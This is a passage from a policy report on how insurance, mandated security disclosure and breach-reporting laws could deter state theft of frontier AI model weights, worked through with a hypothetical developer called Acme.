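| $100 billion | $600 million | $120 million | $480 million |
| Any limit, thefts by states excluded | Nil | Nil | Nil |

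Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, so the $100 billion policy is hypothetical. Even the discount on that policy would pay for less than half of the defences.

Real premiums would be higher than expected claims because insurers also charge for their costs, their uncertainty and the capital they must hold against a rare but enormous loss. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 10%, Acme's $1 billion policy would cost $100 million a year. Even if the insurer waived the entire premium in return for the defences, Acme would save only a tenth of what they cost.

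The insurer could go further and refuse to cover Acme without the defences. If insurance were compulsory, that would be a powerful threat, because Acme could not operate without a policy. But Acme would have to spend $1 billion to save the insurer about $5 million in expected claims. If a competitor would sell Acme a policy on easier terms, the insurer would lose the account. An insurer with no competitors could insist on the defences, but it would have little financial reason to.

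### NotPetya, Merck and Lloyd's

The last row of the table is close to what many policies now provide, because insurers often exclude losses from war or state-backed cyberattacks. They began to rewrite these exclusions after the NotPetya attack of June 2017, in which Russian military hackers put destructive software into an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread well beyond Ukraine and wiped the computers of companies that had nothing to do with the conflict. Trout puts the global cost at roughly $10 billion, of which insurers bore about $3 billion.

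The US drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance for losses from a cyberattack. Several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges read the exclusion as applying to military action, and the insurers had not rewritten it to cover cyberattacks. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

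Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required new and renewed standalone cyber policies to explicitly exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Insurers may exclude more. The broadest of the market's model clauses excludes all state cyber operations, and the versions issued in 2023 count copying information as an operation.

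If Acme's policy contained that clause, the insurer could reject a claim because a state had copied the weights. Under the minimum exclusion, the theft alone might not justify a rejection, but the later attack on the power company might if the blackout were serious enough. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure as well as warlike acts, so the insurer might be able to reject the claim without establishing who was responsible.

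If the insurer did rely on a state-attack exclusion, it would normally have to prove that a state was involved. Lloyd's requires policies to set out how the two sides will decide who carried out an attack, and a government's public statement can count as evidence. An official who named the country responsible might therefore help the insurer avoid paying the victims. If nobody identified the thief, Acme would be more likely to be covered, but the victims might struggle to prove their case against Acme.

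An exclusion also affects what an insurer looks for. An insurer that does not cover theft by states has no reason to ask whether Acme's chips come from a reliable source or whether its most trusted staff might be spies. It will ask instead about the criminals Acme already has good commercial reasons to keep out.

### Advocates and a retreating market

Advocates of insurance often point to older technologies. Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe a fire insurer, founded by Benjamin Franklin in Philadelphia in 1752, that encouraged people to build in brick. They expect AI insurers to encourage safety too, by writing standards and auditing developers. All three work or consult for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

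The analogy with fire insurance is weak for theft by states. Unlike a fire, such a theft may go undetected, and the insurer may not have to pay for the harm it causes. A state can also study a developer's defenses and find a way around them.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes compulsory liability insurance. Weil prefers insurers to private verifiers chosen and paid by the developer, because an insurer that approves a dangerous company loses money. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, without judging the technology. Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, since a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

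Weil also argues that largely the same precautions reduce both insurable losses and the risk of catastrophe, including "tighter security against model theft". This is true of measures such as limiting who can copy the weights, but less true of the extra defences needed against states, because an insurer worried about criminals would not pay to block attacks that only states can carry out.

In 2025, while advocates were developing these proposals, three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately.

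In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. The law firm Fenwick describes the exclusion as part of a move to state explicitly which AI risks a policy covers. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also sought exclusions. State regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In March, *Gallagher Re* (2026), an article on a report by that reinsurance broker, described a widening gap between companies' exposure to AI risks and the insurance available.

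These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI in their ordinary work, and insurers did not write them with stolen weights in mind. But a policy that excludes injuries arising from generative AI might also exclude injuries caused with a stolen model. Little insurance is available for developers' own liabilities either. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

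In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), regards insurers' withdrawal from AI as a form of regulation, because companies may not use technology they cannot insure. He makes four proposals, including a government backstop modelled on the US nuclear scheme. He wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. An insurance policy could do that by covering ordinary mistakes made by customers' AI systems, without improving the security of model weights.

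Others want insurers to keep covering AI risks, but with conditions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI website, suggests that insurers require good risk management before offering full cover. This would work only if insurers knew which precautions work and were willing to lose customers who refused to take them.

### Trout's conditions for insurance that reduces harm

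Trout's analysis is the most detailed attempt to work out when insurance makes the companies that buy it safer. Trout first asks whether companies would take too little care without insurance, and then whether insurers could increase that care by more than moral hazard would reduce it.

On the first step, he finds several reasons to expect frontier developers to take too little care. They are racing for market share. Each pays for its own safety research while competitors share the benefits. One company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He thinks a shortage of money matters less, because the largest developers could pay any sum that insurers could realistically cover.

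The second step depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market.

| Factor | When insurers are most likely to reduce harm | Theft of weights by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A few large companies | Fits |
| Risk | Large losses, clear liability, and claims that follow soon after the mistake | Only the size fits |
| Insurer | A specialist, ideally owned by its customers | Would have to be created |
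| Market | One insurer or very few | Would probably need a law |

The studies Trout collects show that the effect of insurance on safety depends on the type of risk. In one, drivers who chose to let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against rare but severe pollution, such as leaks from underground fuel tanks, appears to have reduced accidents, but insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made matters worse. None of these cases involved an opponent trying to defeat the precautions, and Trout acknowledges that insurers face significant extra difficulties when losses come from crime or deliberate misuse.

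Claims may also arrive too late for higher premiums to change anybody's behaviour. Asbestos insurers received enormous claims decades after workers had breathed in the dust. Similarly, a theft of weights in 2027 might be discovered in 2029 and cause a provable injury in 2032. Many policies cover only claims made during the policy year, so Acme's insurer in 2027 might collect its premium and never pay for harm caused by the weak security it approved.

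Trout contrasts two ways of making insurance compulsory. The worse one applies to many companies and many kinds of harm, requires only about $100 million of coverage, and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete for the business and learn little about the risk until claims came in. The largest developers would use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little independence from it.

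Trout's preferred insurance mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes. It would require coverage limits of at least $2 billion, prohibit the usual exclusions, accept only financially strong insurers, and bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. Trout expects this to produce a single specialist insurer with a strong reason to study the risk before anything goes wrong. He also wants liability to be clear and preferably strict. Under a negligence standard, courts usually compare a developer's conduct with normal industry practice, so a monopoly insurer could keep its claims down by discouraging better industry standards.

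He concludes that insurance has great potential to make frontier AI safer, but only under a carefully designed law. The case for it is strongest for accidents that become obvious and that victims can trace to a developer. It is weaker for stolen weights, because the low chance of detection and proof that weakens liability would also limit a specialist insurer.

### Compulsory limits, a mutual or a government backstop

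A law that set a high minimum coverage limit and prohibited state-attack exclusions would remove the most obvious gap in cover. It would also have to define theft broadly. One policy described by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, defines a computer attack as including "an unauthorized person gaining access to the computer system". An engineer who had permission to use the model weights and copied them for a foreign intelligence service might not count as unauthorized.

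An insurance requirement would leave developers with expensive policies or none at all. Trout expects few insurers to voluntarily offer catastrophe cover much above $500 million, and cover for attacks by states would be even harder to find. If developers had to stop work because nobody would insure them, the law would in effect be a ban that legislators had never voted for. Trout proposes a joint underwriting association, through which the government makes insurers share a risk that none will take alone. He expects its premiums to be substantially higher than those of an insurer owned by the developers.

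Nuclear power companies already have a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, and Trout thinks one would be the best outcome for AI. Developers could lend it engineers, which would help with the shortage of expertise. A mutual would also have a reason to improve its weakest member's security, because a thief can choose among victims. If Acme's defences simply drive a state to steal Beta's model instead, an insurer that covers only Acme still saves money, but a mutual that covers both does not.

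But the developers would own the mutual and would have to agree to its rules. With a $2 billion limit for each member, Acme's defences would save the mutual at most $9.6 million a year in expected claims, so members would be unlikely to vote for rules that cost each of them $1 billion. They might also agree on modest standards that inconvenienced none of them, which would give competition authorities reason to watch them.

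A mutual could do more by sharing costs. Acme would buy the defences if they cost it $0.4 billion a year or less. Suppose there were five developers, and $0.75 billion of the $1 billion annual cost went on designs, tests and research that all five could use. Acme would pay $0.15 billion for its share of that work and $0.25 billion for its own buildings and staff, or $0.4 billion in total. If less than three-quarters of the cost could be shared, Acme would have to pay more than that. The calculation also assumes that rivals would share the details of their defences, which would make the mutual a target for spies.

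With a government backstop, taxpayers would cover losses beyond what private insurers could bear. The US created one for terrorism after the attacks of September 11. Those attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. For Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares losses from certified attacks with insurers, up to a combined $100 billion a year.

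A similar scheme could cover thefts by states, and the government could use secret intelligence when setting the price. But developers and insurers might both take less care if taxpayers bore the worst losses. Woods and Moore, quoted in Boing Boing's *Why haven't cyberinsurers exerted more pressure on companies* (2019), advised against government reinsurance for cyber risks until there was an observed shortage of cover. There is now some evidence of such a shortage for AI catastrophes.

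To limit moral hazard, the government could base developers' premiums on their security, or refuse to cover developers whose security is below a certain level. Officials would then need much the same information as they would for a security mandate, which is also true of a tax on risk, and taxpayers would also bear the losses.

### What Price–Anderson offers

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for combining private insurance, shared liability and government support. Power companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because they could not buy enough insurance. The Act required them to carry what insurers would sell, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million beyond that. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with payments from the industry, and in 2024 it extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

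| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Every reactor operator in the scheme, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion, with about 95 reactors |
| Beyond the total | Nobody automatically: Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

Operators pay the second layer in instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor each year. The law directs all claims to the operator, even if a supplier made the mistake, so victims do not have to work out whom to sue. After a serious accident, the operator also gives up the main legal defences, including the argument that it was not careless.

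The private layer has worked well in some respects. American Nuclear Insurers, the joint association that provides it, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Trout reports that its ratings correlate with regulators' findings. According to a 1981 analysis of premiums, insurers were assuming about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government study then available had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the insurers have always worked alongside a federal regulator that licenses reactors and can shut them down, so they are not solely responsible for safer plants.

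The second layer spreads each loss across many companies, which is harder in AI. With only five developers, each would have to promise a little over $3 billion to match the nuclear total, or $20 billion to cover the $100 billion harm from a theft at Acme. Weil recommends this kind of sharing because it gives each developer a reason to care about its rivals' security, but it can also weaken a developer's incentive to maintain its own. If shared payments replaced Acme's individual liability, Acme would owe $20 billion after a theft from its own data centre instead of $50 billion. The defences would then save it about $0.1 billion a year in expected damages, down from $0.24 billion. A drafter could avoid this by first charging the developer whose weights were stolen, then charging its rivals only for what remained.

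Nuclear accidents are also much easier to detect than thefts of model weights. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Instruments recorded the damage, everyone knew which company ran the plant, and the people affected lived nearby. Within days, insurers were paying the living expenses of families who had left the area. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. After an undetected theft of weights, no visible event would prompt insurers to pay, and the first people injured might be in another country.

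The nuclear scheme also excludes claims arising from an act of war, and federal safety rules do not require companies to design reactors to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States. Congress left the danger of such attacks mainly to the government. A similar scheme for model weights would need to cover losses from attacks by hostile states, which insurers most want to avoid.

An AI insurance scheme could avoid having to trace harm by paying a fixed sum into a public fund as soon as anyone proved a theft. Acme's insurer would then pay after 30% of thefts instead of 6%. On a $1 billion policy, the defences would reduce expected claims from $30 million to $6 million a year, so a fair premium discount would be $24 million a year. For Acme to buy the defences for the discount alone, the policy would have to pay $35 billion per theft, which is also the fixed penalty needed at that chance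 of detection. This is well above the $20 billion that Trout estimates commercial insurers could cover.

The insurer would also save money whenever a theft went unnoticed, so it would have little reason to pay for better detection. If the policy paid Acme itself, Acme would have a reason to look for thefts and report them, but the payout would partly compensate it for its own weak defences.

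## Requiring developers to publish their security practices

A duty to publish security practices can work even if nobody discovers a theft, because readers can react to weak security before anyone exploits it. Their reaction would have to be large to change what Acme does. The defences cost $1 billion a year and save Acme $0.16 billion in lost business, so for Acme to break even, publication would have to make them worth another $0.84 billion a year, or $0.60 billion if Acme also faced liability. If Acme sold $30 billion of services a year and kept 40% of any extra sales as profit (also illustrative figures), the published defences would have to win or keep sales equal to 7% of its total, or 5% with liability.

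### Readers who care about state attackers

| Reader | Reason to care about theft by a state | Ability to judge the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Weak: they worry about their own data | Low to moderate |
| Government customers | Strong, especially for defence and intelligence agencies | High, and they can demand private evidence |
| Investors | Only if the theft lowers the company's value | Low |
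| The developer's staff | Varies | High for those who work on security |
| Rival developers | Mixed: a theft elsewhere may help or hurt them | High |
| Regulators, courts and insurers | Depends on the law and the policy | Low without expert help |

The law firm ZwillGen expects state AI laws to influence contracts, investors' due diligence and customers' expectations, even at companies the laws don't cover (*California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation*, 2025). A defence ministry has more reason than any other customer to ask how a developer guards against spies, but it gains little from published security practices because it can put security requirements in its contract and inspect the developer's building.

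Employees can compare what a developer publishes with what it does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors. OpenAI dismissed him after the memo and said the concerns he had raised were not the reason. If a developer has published a security commitment, an employee in a dispute like this can report that the company promised a particular safeguard and never installed it, instead of relying on their own opinion of its security.

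A strong published commitment might embarrass rivals into matching it, but a weak one could lead them to lower their own standards by showing how little they can get away with.

Courts might give published practices more force than developers intended. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in US negligence cases. It also cites research in the nuclear industry, where judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk could reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. That gives careful developers a reason to document their practices, but the same records would help a victim's lawyer make a case against a developer that knows its defences will not stop an attack by a state.

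### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish a security framework, in which they state how they assess dangers and protect their model weights. The three measures apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

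| Law | When the framework duty starts | What the framework must cover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Ten topics, including practices to secure "unreleased model weights" | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar topics in more detail | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Similar topics | Similar to California's |

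*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and to review it at least once a year. The developer must also describe how it stops insiders and outsiders from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission. No clause sets a minimum level of security or mentions states.

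The statute doesn't define "unreleased". The word probably refers to weights that the developer has not made public for download, which would include those of a model that customers use over the internet. But a developer could argue that it released such a model when it started selling access. A drafter could avoid the dispute by writing "all model weights that the developer has not made publicly available for download".

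The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers dangers from storing a model as well as from using it, but it includes cyberattacks only if the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight". If the foreign service's staff directed the stolen model at every stage of the attack on the power company, the attack would probably not count. Acme would still have to describe how it protects its weights, but it could choose its level of protection without considering such attacks.

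Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The redaction clause does not require them to send that text to the state. ZwillGen advises companies against redacting so much that the disclosure loses its purpose.

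Legislators in both states had considered stronger duties. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator. It would have required reasonable protection against unauthorised access, including by "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors", which covers state hackers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes SB 53 as an attempt to step back from direct mandates and reach similar goals through transparency (*California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, 2025).

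New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for repeat violations. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised that version for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law and lower the fines to the amounts in the table.

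### The incentive to promise little

These laws make a developer's promises enforceable but let the developer decide what to promise. If Acme's framework commits it to defences against nation-state attackers and Acme doesn't build them, California's attorney general can sue. If the framework commits it only to "industry-standard safeguards", Acme can legally leave those defences out.

The fines are too small to hold Acme to an expensive promise. Breaking it would save Acme $1 billion a year, and the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Even if a court counted each day as a separate violation, a year's fines would total at most $365 million.

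Larger fines would work better here than they do for thefts, because an inspector or an employee can discover a broken promise before anyone steals anything. If there were an 80% chance each year that somebody would expose Acme's missing defences, the fine would have to be $0.84 billion ÷ 0.8, or about $1.05 billion a year. That is far less than the $35 billion penalty needed if the state could fine Acme only after a detected theft. But with fines that large, Acme's lawyers would advise it not to promise the defences.

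SB 53 lets a developer withdraw a security commitment by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification might be that the measures were too expensive or that no competitor had adopted them. Critics can quote it, but the statute sets no standard it must meet.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This discourages lying, but it also makes vague wording safer than precise wording. ARI wants a federal law to let agencies set minimum standards, based partly on best practices that emerge from the industry's own commitments. A legislature that preferred to rely on disclosure could at least require every developer to answer the same specific questions, so that none could skip a topic.

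### What developers have promised about states

The main developers published frameworks before any law required them to. They revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer and document | What it said about state attackers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | Its "ASL-3" security standard excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" |
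| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Recommended security in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research, and lower levels for other dangerous models |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Listed types of security control without tying them to a RAND level |
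| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Aimed to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor" |

Anthropic and xAI state unusually clearly that readers should not expect these measures to stop a determined state. Meta's promise sounds broader, but anyone trying to show that Meta had broken it would first have to establish what was commercially practicable for Meta. Google DeepMind's statement was the most ambitious, but it was a recommendation for models that might exist later. Google DeepMind also warned in its framework that one developer's security is worth much less if others do not adopt similar measures, which is the same problem Acme has with Beta.

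Anthropic weakened its security commitment shortly before having to meet it. In May 2025, about a week before announcing that Claude Opus 4 would be its first model to run under the ASL-3 standard, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against employees with lasting access to the systems that process weights. Recruiting such an employee would be one of the easiest ways for a foreign intelligence service to gain access. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had lowered the bar at the last minute. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

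OpenAI said in its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

European rules have not extended these commitments much. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed, calls for developers to state which attackers they will defend against. At a minimum, they must defend against insiders and against outsiders who do not work for a state.

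### What Anthropic told investors about theft

Companies that sell shares to the public face older disclosure duties. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It filed confidentially in June, according to CBS News (*OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for an AI arms race*), and is now preparing to go public in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

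Anthropic's prospectus describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). It also warns that spies might get jobs at the company under false identities, or that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The prospectus has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which went public in June (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

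These warnings help protect Anthropic if investors later claim it misled them. An investor can't learn from them how likely a theft is, or whether Anthropic's security is better than a competitor's. A company can add a page of warnings without spending anything on security.

Investors who wanted more security would also have little power to demand it. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. They can sell their shares, but they may see no reason to. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. A $2 billion loss, the amount of business Acme would lose after a theft, would be less than 0.2% of that.

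### The SEC's rule on annual cybersecurity disclosure

Since the end of 2023, an SEC rule has required public companies in the US to explain in each annual report how they assess and manage material cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks, and which managers are responsible. Anthropic will now have to make these disclosures too.

In 2022 the SEC had proposed requiring companies to disclose more detail, including whether any director had expertise in cybersecurity. Companies objected that a detailed account of their defences would help hackers. The final rule dropped the disclosure about directors and required a description of "processes" instead of policies and procedures, partly to avoid exposing operational details.

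The resulting filings tend to follow the rule's outline. A typical company states that it has a security programme based on a recognised standard, often NIST's, that it tests its systems, sometimes with outside help, and that a chief information security officer reports to a committee of the board. Two companies with very different security could file almost the same text, because the filings tell investors who is in charge but usually not which attackers the company could stop, what the tests found, or how much the company spends.

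Research on earlier filings suggests that their wording can carry some information. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013), in *Information Systems Research*, compared companies' descriptions of security risks with the breaches they later announced. Companies that described steps to reduce the risks were less likely to announce a breach than those that described only the dangers. Perhaps careful companies had more to write about. The study doesn't show that writing about security made companies more careful, and it covered a period when they had more freedom over what to disclose. Once a regulator requires every company to describe its precautions, those with weak security learn to use the same phrases.

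It is hard to tell whether the 2023 rule improved security. It took effect for nearly all US public companies at about the same time, leaving no good comparison group. The SEC also began requiring companies to report material incidents in the same month, so a rise in reported breaches could reflect better reporting rather than worse security. The rule is also limited to risks that matter to a company's investors, which may not include the harm that stolen model weights do to strangers.

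### How the SolarWinds case ended

The SEC's most important attempt to punish false claims about security arose from the Russian intrusion into SolarWinds. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud, the first time it had brought such a case against a security chief.

SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website claiming that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required. According to the SEC, the company's staff knew these claims were false. In one internal presentation, Brown had written that the state of its security "leaves us in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets".

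In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He let the fraud claim over the Security Statement continue, because an investor could have relied on its specific claims about passwords and access, which the SEC alleged were untrue. He dismissed the claims about the general warnings in SolarWinds' SEC filings, finding that they had disclosed the risk of cyberattacks clearly enough. He also rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls. Accepting that argument would have let the SEC police security directly.

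The surviving claim never reached trial because the SEC permanently dropped the whole case in November 2025, without a penalty. The SEC said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Investors had done better with a private suit, which SolarWinds settled for $26 million in 2022.

The 2024 ruling shows that a company can face a fraud claim over what it publishes about its security, even if a state carried out the attack. It also shows that companies can avoid such a claim by being vague, because SolarWinds faced one over its specific claims about passwords but not over its broad warnings. A lawyer advising Acme would draw the same conclusion as from SB 53 and remove any sentence that somebody could later check against the facts.

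### Does disclosure help attackers?

Foreign intelligence services may read a developer's framework more carefully than its customers do. If Acme published that it keeps its logs for 90 days, a spy who had broken in could wait until day 91 before copying anything, by which time the records of the break-in would be gone. A state could use a list of Acme's security products to decide which flaws to look for, and a list of the staff who can reach the weights to decide whom to recruit.

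Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Attackers will learn the design eventually, and outside experts can't find mistakes in a design they haven't seen.

Peter Swire, a law professor, set out in 2004 when secrecy improves security and when it does not. It adds little if attackers can easily try again and learn from each failure, as they can with software that anyone may download. It helps more if each attempt is difficult or risky and the defences are unlike anyone else's. Model weights are closer to the second case. A developer's internal network is unusual, a spy who trips a hidden alarm may lose months of work, and a single successful theft loses the weights for good. The objection that publication helps attackers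 is therefore strong for the details of a developer's defences. It is much weaker for the overall level of protection, because a state able to mount an OC4 operation can probably find out whether a company is closer to SL2 or SL4.

A rule can require developers to publish the outcomes of security tests instead of their configurations. Acme could report that ten outside experts spent three months trying to copy its weights and failed, without describing the alarms that caught them. Readers would still need to know how capable the testers were and what access they started with. Such a test would be good evidence of protection against criminal groups, since RAND's OC3 class, which includes them, describes a team of that size. It would be weaker evidence of protection against states, because no company can hire 1,000 people for several years to imitate an OC5 operation.

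Under confidential filing, developers give officials the details and the public a summary. The first version of the RAISE Act would have let New York officials see unredacted protocols on request. But an agency that held every developer's security plans would be a target for hackers. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, and officials linked the hackers to China. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the plans at the developer's offices and taking no copies.

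An auditor could also examine everything in private and publish only an opinion, as accountants do with company finances. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software makers must document their work in enough detail for safety authorities to audit it. The opinion's value depends on what the auditor is asked to check. Confirmation that Acme followed its framework tells readers little if Acme promised little in it, and Illinois's compulsory audits will check this kind of compliance. Kierans and colleagues also describe research which found that companies in Japan's nuclear industry complied formally while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

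### An empty disclosure and a checkable one

Acme could publish the following statement and probably satisfy a law that asks only how it approaches security:

> Acme takes the security of its models extremely seriously. We maintain robust administrative, technical and physical safeguards, informed by leading industry standards and designed to protect unreleased model weights from a wide range of threats, including sophisticated actors. We regularly review these safeguards and strengthen them as appropriate.

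No employee could prove this false, and no customer could use it to compare Acme with Beta. A checkable version would be longer and less flattering:

> This statement covers every copy of the weights of our five most capable models, including unreleased models and copies held by cloud providers. On 1 March 2027, all these copies met RAND's benchmarks for SL3, but none met those for SL4. We do not expect our defences to stop a leading state-backed group that targets us. From September to November 2026, ten outside specialists with a budget of $1 million and an ordinary employee's access tried to copy the weights and failed. They found two serious weaknesses. We have fixed one and will fix the other by 30 June 2027. We will meet SL4 by 31 December 2028. If we miss that date, we will announce it within 30 days and will not begin training a more capable model until we meet SL4. The assessor named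 below chose the testers, saw our full records and confirms this statement. We paid its fee. We have left out network layouts, product names and alarm settings, which the regulator has inspected at our offices.

Acme's engineers would know whether every copy met SL3. A customer could compare Acme's level with Beta's, and a court wouldn't have to work out what "robust" means to decide whether Acme had missed the 2028 deadline. The assessor would still have to interpret RAND's benchmarks where they are incomplete.

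A spy reading the statement would learn that Acme has not reached SL4, but could probably have discovered that anyway. The spy would not learn where the remaining weakness is. A legislature worried about even this much disclosure could let Acme keep an unfixed weakness secret until the repair date, as long as the regulator knew about it.

Acme would not volunteer the third sentence under "Level" or the promise to stop training. A law could require that sentence by making every developer name the strongest class of attacker it expects to stop. A disclosure requirement alone could not secure the promise, because "we have no plans to reach SL4" would be an equally truthful answer. Acme could give that answer and comply fully without spending any of the $1 billion. It would start to spend the money only if enough customers left, or if officials who read the answer had the power to require something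 better.

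## Requiring developers to report breaches and thefts

Requiring developers to report breaches can give officials time to prepare before a thief uses stolen weights, though it cannot recover the weights. If the US government knew that a foreign intelligence service had Acme's model, it could test what the model does without its safeguards, warn power companies and hospitals, and tell other developers how the intruder got in. Drafters have to decide what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, what it contains and who may investigate.

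### A theft that injures nobody

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of Acme's newest model in March 2027. Acme finds out in July, and nobody dies or is injured that year. The table applies three state laws, the EU's code of practice and two US House bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), to this theft as if both bills had become law.

| Rule | Must Acme report the theft? | Deadline for reportable incidents | Who receives the report |
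|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if Acme has signed it and it covers the model | 5 days | European AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 72 hours | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department |
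| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, if the Commerce Department has designated the model | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce |

All three state laws define a critical safety incident the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If the foreign service used Acme's model against the power company in 2029 and patients died, Acme would not have to report the theft until after the attack, when it discovered that the stolen weights had led to the deaths. It might never discover that, because investigators may be unable to tell which model wrote the malicious code.

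The state laws have a shorter deadline for emergencies, but it has the same gap. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to report if it discovers that "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death", according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule, read literally, would not apply even if Acme expected an attack within days.

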